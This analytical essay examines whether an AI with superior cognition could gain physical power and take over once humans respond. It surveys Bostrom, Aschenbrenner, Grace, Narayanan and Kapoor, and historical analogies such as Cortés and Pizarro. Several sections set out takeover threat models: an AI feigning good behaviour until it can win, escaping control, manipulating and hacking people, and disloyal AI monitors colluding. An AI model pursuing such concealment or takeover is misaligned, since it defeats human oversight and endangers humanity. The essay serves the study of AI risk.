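# How far superior cognition translates into physical power once countermeasures respond

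## The question and the terms it needs

An AI takeover occurs when an AI system, or several acting together, gains control of the future against the will of humanity as a whole. Writers on AI risk have described many routes to takeover. In many of them, a system that thinks much better than people uses that advantage to gain control of armies, factories, power grids and other physical things. Much of the evidence on whether this would work comes from wars, games between unequal players and the history of industry rather than from AI.

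The question concerns a system that out-thinks every human opponent but begins with no army, factory or legal authority. People react once they notice what it is doing. How much of the physical world can it come to control, and can it keep that control as they respond?

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, finds the usual argument for a pessimistic answer in four speakers. They argue that AI will pass human-level intelligence, that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and that humans therefore cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest it. This argument needs an account of how the cognitive ability to model and predict people becomes the power to beat them in a contest.

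People who want to win an AI race and people who fear AI often both assume that a large enough lead in intelligence brings overwhelming power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three groups. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower all its rivals. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect such an AI to escape human control and destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Only adherents of the replacement doctrine, who expect AI to take over much human work inside a recognisable economy, deny that AI will yield military technology that lets one actor prevail over everyone else.

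Some definitions of *superintelligence* largely settle the question in advance. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the word for AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including economic and military ones. A system that surpasses humanity in war and industry already has physical power or a ready way to get it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, define superintelligence by problem-solving ability instead. Such a system reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that its interfaces with the world, along with legal constraints, will "matter greatly". The report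 does not cover forecasts about robotics, where most of the difficulty lies.

### From thought to physical effect

Turning an idea into a physical effect requires a plan, information, access, people or machines that act, materials, and time. A system trying to produce a thousand drones, for example, needs a design and a schedule. It needs information about which factories have spare capacity and which suppliers have motors in stock. It also needs access, meaning a bank account, a login or a company that can sign contracts. People or machines have to wind the coils, drive the lorries and test the aircraft. The materials include copper, lithium and carbon fibre, which exist in limited amounts at particular places. The work takes weeks or months, during which other people may notice it.

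A countermeasure can target any of these links. Opponents can change their routines so that the plan no longer fits, keep their data off networks, freeze the account, warn the workers, embargo the motors or act first. They need to understand only the link they break. A bank that freezes the account on a routine suspicion of fraud stops the drones without knowing they were planned.

If each of the six links has a 90% chance of holding, and the links fail independently, the whole chain has about a 53% chance of holding (0.9⁶). Better thinking can make each link more reliable and can also supply spare chains. With two independent chains at 53% each, the chance that at least one works is about 78%, and with five it is about 98%. Most of that gain depends on the chains failing independently. If the first failure alerts the defenders, they will watch for the others too, and the spare chains will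 tend to fail together.

### Definitions

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive advantage | One side's lead in planning, prediction, invention, speed of thought or modelling of its opponent | A chess engine finds a forced win that its human opponent misses |
| Physical power | The ability to move, make, protect or destroy things in the world, directly or through people and machines that obey | A port authority can keep a ship from unloading because the crane drivers follow its orders |
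| Takeover | An AI system, or several acting together, gaining control of the future against the will of humanity as a whole | AI systems direct the world's armies and factories, and no alliance of people can stop them or change their aims |
| Countermeasure | A change in equipment, tactics or organisation made to cancel an opponent's advantage | A bank replaces passwords with hardware keys after thieves learn to steal passwords |
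| Measure-countermeasure cycle | The repeated sequence in which one side gains an advantage, the other cancels it, and the first looks for a new one | Spammers misspell words to get past a filter, engineers retrain the filter, and the spammers switch to pictures of text |
| Response lag | The time from first use of a new measure until an effective countermeasure is in wide use | A bank takes 100 days to close off a new kind of fraud at all its branches |
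| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals together | One state can disarm every nuclear rival before any of them can fire back |

Response lag has four parts: noticing a problem, diagnosing it, developing a fix and fielding it. Suppose the bank needs 5 days to notice the fraud, 10 to diagnose it, 25 to develop a fix and 60 to install it everywhere. If an AI tool cuts development from 25 days to one, the lag falls only from 100 days to 76, because installation still takes 60. Defenders can use AI too, but it speeds up some parts of their response more than others.

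Lags also change during a contest. The Modern War Institute at West Point (MWI) describes the war in Ukraine as an arms race in which each innovation has given its user a briefer advantage than the one before. SLDinfo's defence commentary *Why Military Superiority Is Always a Snapshot, Never a Destination* (2026) generalises from such cases, arguing that any technical edge becomes a baseline and then a known vulnerability, and that the side that moves through these stages faster prevails. This weakens the hope that adaptation alone will contain a superior mind, which may have its next advantage ready by the time its adversaries have countered the last.

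A decisive strategic advantage is always relative to the opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Cognitive advantage is relative too. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a moving target, because people with better tools become more capable, so a system's lead over people working alone may be much larger than its lead over people who have AI of their own.

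Takeover is an outcome, and a decisive strategic advantage is a position from which one actor could bring it about. An AI without such a position could still do catastrophic damage, for instance in an attack that also destroyed the AI, but that would not be a takeover. An AI that escapes its operators' control also does not take over just by doing so. Barnett and Scher make this distinction by reserving "loss of control", their nearest equivalent to "takeover", for humanity losing its ability to influence the future.

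### Three kinds of cognitive advantage

A side can out-think its opponent by making better decisions with the same means, by deciding faster, or by inventing new means. Evidence about one of these is a poor guide to the others.

Superior cognition can produce better decisions with the same means, as when two commanders have equal troops and one places them better. Chess is the cleanest example, since both players start with identical pieces and know all the rules. The available means still limit what good decisions can achieve. Ten well-commanded soldiers can be as effective as a larger force, and the quantity of interest is how much larger.

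Genewein and colleagues list speed among the advantages of digital minds, along with larger memory and the ability to copy a system with everything it has learned. More computing power lets a system think faster, but it does not speed up physical actions such as driving a lorry. If deciding takes time *d* and acting takes time *a*, a side that cuts its deciding time to zero speeds up the whole cycle by a factor of (*d* + *a*)/*a*. If deciding takes two days and acting takes eight, the factor is 1.25. If deciding takes an hour and acting takes a second, as can happen on a computer network, the factor is about 3,600. Faster thinking therefore helps far more in a cyberattack than in a siege.

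The *invention of new means* can change what existing forces are worth, as aircraft and nuclear weapons did. An article in Military Strategy Magazine defines such a "disruptive innovation" as a novelty that fundamentally changes battlefield relationships, force structures and the character of war itself, and calls the American search for one a hunt for a "silver bullet". An invention can overcome the limits that existing means place on what good decisions can achieve. But somebody has to build it, and the article stresses that peacetime planners can only guess how a new idea will perform, because only combat reveals what works.

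People who expect a great deal from superior cognition tend to be thinking of invention, while sceptics often reply with examples of decisions in which the available tools and resources are fixed. Both groups can be right about their own examples.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now leads people in parts of mathematics and software but has achieved much less in physical work. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. In software, Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs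 that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted the patches. Models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap is wider with robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and played the toy piano perfectly. Across all the models, 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put five dishes in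 the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Costs show the same contrast. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each took $100 to $1,000 of computing. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that the top language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of model use. The $115 is close to the low end of the estimate for a mathematical result. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expects some of the ideas to find uses once people understand them.

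Robots in commercial use do narrower work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey from February, found that companies already rely on autonomous robots to deliver food and carry goods around warehouses. Most handling and assembly remained in the laboratory, where robots typically worked at a third to a tenth of human speed. Chinese garment makers are trying out humanoids that separate and align pieces of fabric. The manager of the firm that builds them told Xinhua that the robots perform individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people (*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026).

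These figures may soon be out of date. Playground, which offers robot evaluations as a service, calculates that the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed 2024 rival doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. If the recent pace held for another year, the top model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter. The recent pace is based on three months of data, which is a short period for judging which pace will continue.

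### Three views and where they part

One view is that a large enough cognitive lead wins, because the AI system finds ways to gain power that its opponents fail to foresee or block in time. A second is that resources, chance and adaptation limit what any cognitive lead can achieve, and that opponents cancel most advantages before they become decisive. A third is that power comes through production and institutions, so AI gains it mainly as people build machines for it to run and give it the work of firms, ministries and armies.

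The views part on six points:

- **How far quality offsets numbers.** A system that starts with few people and machines must get far more out of each of them than its opponents do.
- **How long a lead lasts.** This depends on the response lag, and on whether the leader can produce new measures faster than opponents cancel the old ones.
- **What reasoning cannot find out.** Some facts come only from experiment or from an opponent's actual behaviour, and no amount of thought replaces the missing observation.
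- **How fast machines can be made.** A design for a weapon has no effect until factories have turned it out in number.
- **Who would act for the AI.** Until it has capable robots, it depends on computers that other people own, and on people it has persuaded, paid or deceived.
- **Whether there is time to respond.** Adaptation protects only those who survive the first blow, so an attack that does its damage before anyone has diagnosed it would leave the defenders' skill at adapting unused.

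## The case that a large cognitive lead wins

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that humans dominate other animals because of abilities that only the human brain has, so a machine with greater general intelligence could become extremely powerful, possibly beyond human control. Other writers have since added arguments about invention, war and conquest.

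### Six superpowers

Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world and calls them superpowers. The AI researcher Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. The last column below adds an example of how each skill could lead to another.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | How it could lead to another |
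|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself smarter | It designs whatever skill it lacks |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | It works out which skill to acquire next |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support | It persuades human researchers to improve it |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Stolen computers run its research |
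| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance | It sells its inventions |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | It hires engineers and rents computers |

An AI would not need all six abilities at the start. Grace gives the example of a system that is good at AI research and uses it to build its own social skills. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader calls intelligence amplification the most important of the six but doubts that it is the only sufficient one. A system good enough at manipulation could get human researchers to do the work, and one good at business or hacking could pay for it.

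Bostrom, however, counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that hacks better than any human team still lacks the hacking superpower if the world's defenders, with AI tools of their own, can match it together. Once a system has one superpower, it can plausibly get the others, so the hard part is getting the first while opponents can still respond. One of Grace's readers says that if an AI traded shares so well that it collected trillions of dollars, the world would close its stock markets rather than tolerate this. Closing the markets would work even if nobody understood the AI's trading strategy, but it would be too late if the AI had already spent the money.

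### The unnamed winning move

Sceptics often ask exactly how an AI would win. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people's failure to name the winning move is no evidence that none exists. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Their chapter on a conflict with a superintelligence is called "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with such systems "a dicey affair".

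The argument relies on what King (2023) calls Vinge's principle in *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*. The principle is that people can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would be that smart too. A beginner playing a grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. King also quotes Murray Campbell, one of the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue, who says that computers play the move they calculate to be best even if it looks absurd. If a smarter agent did the same, defenders might dismiss its winning plan because it looked silly.

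If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a winning plan exists, and a 10% chance that people would have found it if it did, the fact that nobody has found one should lower their estimate to about 47%. The failure to name a plan is therefore very weak evidence against one, but it isn't evidence for one either. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can't beat a competent opponent, because no winning plan exists.

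In *The problem* (2025), MIRI accepts that predicting what a superintelligence would do seems impossible, but sees no reason for optimism in this, because most of the goals such a system might have would be very bad for people. This argument bears more on how bad an AI's victory would be than on how likely it is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response, but that figure depends on their beliefs about AI's goals as well as its power. Some critics of the book accept its claim about power. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the authors should have done much more to spell out and defend some of their other assumptions, but grants that a superintelligence "could probably kill us".

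### Invention and the lead of months

The main reason to expect a much smarter opponent to find a winning plan is that people have probably discovered only a small part of what technology can do. Armies build their defences against weapons they know about. The smarter opponent could look for a weapon nobody has thought of, instead of using familiar ones more skilfully. An unfamiliar weapon takes longer to notice and diagnose, so the war may be over before its victims begin to develop a counter.

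Grace questioned whether superior intelligence would give AI an overwhelming advantage. In a short reply, Soares cited ribosomes as proof that "cognition-bound" superpowers exist. A ribosome is a molecular machine, found in every living cell, that reads a genetic message and assembles the protein it describes. Given different messages, ribosomes make spider silk, snake venom and muscle. The machinery and raw materials are cheap and abundant. People mostly lack the knowledge of which message to write, so a mind with that knowledge could make extraordinary things with very little equipment.

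The example shows that matter can do far more than engineers can yet make it do, but not that thinking alone is enough to find out how. Evolution produced silk and venom without thinking, through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. Somebody also has to make the DNA and put it into a cell, and a laboratory can refuse the order.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the argument from invention to war between states in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robot factories would then mass-produce the new weapons. He writes that "no godlike advances are necessary", since a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was enough for the American-led coalition to crush Iraq in 1991. He thinks a lead of one to three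 years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough if AI systems improve one another very quickly.

Aschenbrenner's figures support his claim about years better than his claim about months. If technology advances ten times faster than usual, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about the gap he sees in 1991, but a six-month lead equals only five. To get 20 years of progress out of six months, technology would have to advance 40 times faster than usual. The claim about months therefore depends on weapons that need little manufacturing, and he suggests weapons of this kind: hacking that shuts down older militaries, small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and engineered diseases.

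Adherents of the dominance doctrine add that the lead would grow. According to Amadori and colleagues, they reason that once AI does most AI research, the side with the better AI also improves it faster, so even a small initial gap becomes impossible to close. But theft could close it, and Aschenbrenner himself warns that security at American AI companies is so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or a finished system. Aschenbrenner also expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

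The leader in Aschenbrenner's argument is also a state, with an army, factories and the legal authority to mobilise them. An AI that starts without these would have to get them from someone. His argument is most relevant to AI takeover if a government, afraid of falling behind, asks its AI to design weapons and then operate them.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Bostrom compares people's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an online explainer, argues that if all the world's chimpanzees banded together against humanity, people would defeat them despite being physically weaker, because people are smarter.

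In a review that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the inference. Bostrom attributes humanity's spectacular gain in power to the human brain being somewhat larger and more complex than those of our nearest relatives. Davis points out that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no such gain. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing people to a person facing a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse.

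A second objection is that human power comes from accumulated culture. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no farms, writing or metal tools. Harvard Magazine (2023) describes the work of Joseph Henrich, who argues that natural selection shaped the human capacity for culture directly, not as a by-product of intelligence. Societies that were better at recording and passing on what they knew succeeded more. If Henrich is right, people overpower chimpanzees mainly because thousands of generations have stored what they learned, and a genius raised without that store would be no great threat. One of Grace's readers replies that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did. But they needed clothing and fire to do it, which are also products of culture.

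Another comment on *Superintelligence 8* turns the objection from culture around, suggesting that if power comes from storing and sharing knowledge, a mind that does both much better than people should become very powerful. A person spends about 20 years learning a small fraction of what humanity knows. An AI system begins with a large part of the written record, and its developers can copy whatever it learns into thousands of other systems. This reply seems right about sharing existing knowledge, but much of human culture came from trying things out, and faster copying doesn't make a crop grow sooner or shorten a clinical trial.

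People would also be much better prepared against an AI than chimpanzees are against people, because people can examine an AI's methods, copy them and use other AI systems for defence. Chimpanzees can't study a rifle and make their own, or train another ape to guard them. The comparison still shows that a difference in minds, multiplied by culture, can give one species complete power over another. But it is little evidence of how fast this could happen, since humans took hundreds of thousands of years, and no evidence of what would happen against an opponent that understands the danger.

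### Cortés, Pizarro and Manco Inca

The Spanish conquest of the Americas is a closer comparison, because both sides were human and the conquest took years instead of millennia. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm its rivals as the Spaniards overwhelmed the Aztecs.

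Daniel Kokotajlo made the case in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, replying to people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting, took him hostage and gave orders through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from much richer states, some of which fielded more cannons than he did.

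Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He guesses, as a self-described non-expert, that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of such expeditions and their opponents didn't. He thinks an AI's intelligence might give it the same benefit. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the attacker never has to fight everybody at once.

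Historians give more of the credit to those allies. A reader of the talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, points out that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and sought allies of their own. According to Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors in the final assault on Tenochtitlán, so the Spaniards made up little more than 1% of the army at most. The Tlaxcalans, their most important allies, could reasonably have thought that they were using Cortés to defeat an old enemy. This supports Kokotajlo's account of how the conquest worked, but it weakens the comparison with an AI that overpowers everyone by itself. To win as Cortés did, an AI would need humanity to be divided, and it would need something that one of the factions wanted.

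Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo suggests that disease may have made it easier for the Spaniards to betray their allies afterwards, but he answers that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Afonso succeeded without any plague. But Afonso was trying to hold ports rather than conquer empires. Both conquests of whole empires took place during epidemics, so we can't tell from these cases whether a small force could have conquered an empire without that help.

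The Incas learned to fight the Spaniards. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and besieged them in Cuzco, the Inca capital. His forces trapped Spanish relief columns in narrow gorges, where cavalry could not manoeuvre, and rolled boulders down on them. They also used bolas, weighted cords that wrap around a horse's legs. Early the next year they flooded the fields below the fortress of Ollantaytambo to bog down a mounted attack. Manco's army wiped out four columns of reinforcements, according to Kokotajlo, but it could not retake Cuzco, and its morale and loyalty faded.

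These countermeasures came three and a half years after Pizarro's ambush. By then the Spaniards had killed one emperor, ruled through another, recruited local allies and occupied the capital. The Incas now knew how to beat cavalry in the mountains, but they no longer had a united state that could use this knowledge. Some held out until 1572. A defender's response lag therefore matters relative to the time an attacker needs to turn early victories into lasting control. Pizarro also lengthened the lag by capturing the person who would have organised the response.

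### Waiting until it is safe to fight

People can't start adapting to a threat until they notice it, so those who expect a cognitive lead to win think a capable AI would hide its intentions until resistance was useless. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, as Grace summarises it, the AI first prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping human control. It then acts openly, and may begin by killing people so that nobody is left to oppose it. According to *AI can win a conflict against us*, a misaligned AI's behaviour would depend on its strength. A weak one might obey, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control.

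If a hostile AI would wait to attack until it could win, the history of measures and countermeasures may be a poor guide, because it consists of contests between sides that had already started fighting. Good behaviour would also be weak evidence of good intentions, since a hostile AI would behave like a trustworthy one until it was strong enough to win.

Waiting is risky for the AI too. Preparing a takeover means moving money, running computers and dealing with people, all of which leave traces. If preparations take three years and the chance of discovery is 2% a month, there is about a 52% chance that people discover them before they are finished. Meanwhile the AI's developers may retrain or replace it, and a rival may build something stronger. The AI might have to choose between acting before it was sure of winning and losing its chance. The conquistadors didn't wait until they were certain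 to win, and by Kokotajlo's account they came close to being wiped out several times.

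## The case that resources, chance and adaptation limit it

Most people who hold the second view accept that AI will out-think humans at many tasks, but argue that this lead would bring less power than Bostrom or Aschenbrenner expects, because winning also takes money, allies, equipment and luck, and because opponents respond. Katja Grace collected many of their reasons in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She considers existential risk ("x-risk") from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

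### Intelligence among other advantages

Grace imagines two people, Charlotte and David. Charlotte is more intelligent, and David has more of everything else that brings power, such as money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. The usual case for takeover assumes that Charlotte eventually gains more control than David, but Grace knows of no reason to believe this. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ.

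In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average. Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned a third as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the average.

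Grace rejects the objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to tell us much about AI, arguing that people differ a great deal. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, and guesses at the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random range from 400 to 2,800. But even the cleverest person has one body and one working life, and can't make a million copies of themselves. Grace accepts that quantity matters, and thinks AI systems that are together slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could.

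Her argument is therefore most persuasive against a single system somewhat smarter than a person. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. A system twice as clever as anyone on such a project would reduce the work substantially, but it wouldn't replace the project. It would also depend on what society let it do. Its owners would probably keep the money it earned, and it might have no right to hold property or vote.

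Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that developers will go beyond systems slightly smarter than people and keep building more capable ones until one can overpower humanity. But the level of ability this requires will also rise as people get better at controlling AI and use some AI systems to monitor others. Whether AI ever reaches that level depends on whether its abilities grow faster than the requirement, and on whether the monitoring systems would side with the systems they monitor.

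### How much room there is to do better

Better thinking helps only where a better way of doing something exists. Grace calls the remaining room for improvement "headroom". People already solve Rubik's cubes about as reliably as any machine could, and she suggests that forks are 95% as good as they can be. If so, a perfect designer could add only about 5% to a fork's value. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a more general claim, reported in Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. In his view, increasing it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. He accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed.

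In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to two skills that would help in a takeover. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the human forecasters work in teams with simple software. Much of what happens in both areas is random, and they think skilled people are already close to the best achievable performance. Their prediction about persuasion concerns acts with serious personal consequences. An AI that persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity hasn't shown that it could persuade them to do something dangerous.

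In reply, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that some forecasting error is unavoidable, but they "see no reason to place this at the human level". They suggest that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits, someone in 2010 at individual superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), and someone in 2020 at teams of superforecasters. They concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have little room left for improvement.

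A small improvement can still be decisive in a contest, because a player only has to be better than the opponent. Grace lists competitive tasks among those with plenty of room for improvement, but adds that opponents can recover what they lose. If brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers, for example, conviction rates stay the same. Jenner and Treutlein argue that takeover requires room for improvement in only one task, attacking humanity better than humanity can defend itself. If they are right, it doesn't matter that tasks such as making forks leave little room for improvement, and the argument depends on how well defenders can keep up.

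### Planning in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will far outperform people in many fields. They divide goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. A bridge design or a piece of software is a short-term goal, because people can evaluate it on its own merits. A ten-year company strategy is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Taking over the world would be a long-term goal involving many other people, most of them hard to predict.

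Those who see such limits argue that superior reasoning helps less as plans reach further ahead, because small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system. Suppose errors about a market double every month, and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 64%. A planner that starts with a 1% error can forecast six months ahead. A rival that starts with an error a thousand times smaller can forecast only about 16 months ahead. Beyond that point, neither does better than a simple rule of thumb.

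Barak and Edelman compare two ways of running a company with AI. In one, human leaders use an AI adviser that simulates decisions and explains its suggestions in terms they can check. It might suggest selling a product at a loss, for example, and explain that this would gain market share. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a long-term strategy whose merits nobody can verify until it pays off. Barak and Edelman expect great benefits from AI engineers, some from AI advisers, and little extra from an AI chief executive. If they are right, a hostile AI with a long-term plan would have no overwhelming advantage over people who had short-term AI tools.

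A reader of their essay objects that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works. It could look for plans that don't depend on the unpredictable parts of the world and revise them along the way, as a sailor can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage. But frequent revision also gives defenders more chances to use short-range tools, which can help them analyse each new step.

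Barak and Edelman also doubt that training will produce good long-range planners. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of 100-step attempts will reach the end, but only about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps will. An AI that learns only from the final result would then have very few successes to learn from. AI has still completed long jobs, such as the two-week software translation described earlier. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026, after working with Claude, is consistent with their expectation that AI would surpass people in parts of science. But it also shows that a lot of work can count as "short-term" when a computer can check the result.

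### Whether the tools stay loyal

Many of these arguments compare AI with people who have their own AI tools. Grace points out that an AI artist in 2022 would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 using image generators. An autonomous system would keep an advantage in tasks with many quick steps, because people lose time whenever they consult a tool. The delay matters less for large decisions. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone buying a house has time to use a calculator.

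Human players no longer add anything useful to a chess program. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the people would add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards very fast calculation. Where real-world tasks need such speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems and people keep overall control.

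The most serious objection is that a defender's own tools might turn against the defender. The AI Futures Project notes that ordinary computer security relies on knowing what can be trusted. Gmail's users, for example, can be sure that its spam filter isn't working against them. Intelligence agencies can't be sure of this about their employees, any of whom might be working for another country. If people defend themselves with AI systems that share the attacker's goals, or that the attacker can corrupt, each system they add could make them weaker.

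Barak and Edelman expect tools with short-term goals to be safer, because a tool whose only goal is to finish a piece of code doesn't need world domination to achieve it. They acknowledge in a footnote that training on short tasks might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think avoiding this would be easier than giving a long-term planner the right goals. They also point out that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so a simple, trusted program could check the work of a more capable one.

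Defenders can tolerate some disloyal tools, provided the tools are unlikely to all fail together. Suppose each of three monitoring systems has a 20% chance of being disloyal. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are disloyal is less than 1%. If all three are copies of one model, it is 20%. The "humans with tools" argument is therefore much stronger in a world with many different AI systems than in one that relies mostly on a single model.

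### Keeping capable systems from gaining power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They divide the path to disaster into two steps: capable AI systems gain power, and people then lose control of them. Many people who fear superintelligence expect the first step to happen, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on preventing the first step. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they think people can decide how much access and authority to give AI systems.

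Narayanan and Kapoor borrow many of their methods from engineering and computer security. "Least privilege" gives each program only the access it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, like those that regulators introduced for share trading after the "flash crash" of 2010. Email filters and browser warnings work against phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defences to help against hostile AI as well as human criminals.

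Narayanan and Kapoor's broader strategy is resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm when prevention fails. It includes early-warning systems, stronger defences for critical infrastructure, and control spread among many organisations so that one failure can't bring down everything. Some resilience measures involve trade-offs. For example, releasing powerful models openly gives more defenders access to them, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because of its secrecy and unusual dynamics. That is a large gap for anyone asking whether AI could gain physical power, since armies are the most direct way to get it.

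Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. An AI that hid its intentions could pass that test. They consider deception an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it as well as carry it out. The AI Futures Project argues that cautious organisations won't determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but in one survey 51% of government employees already used AI daily or several times a week.

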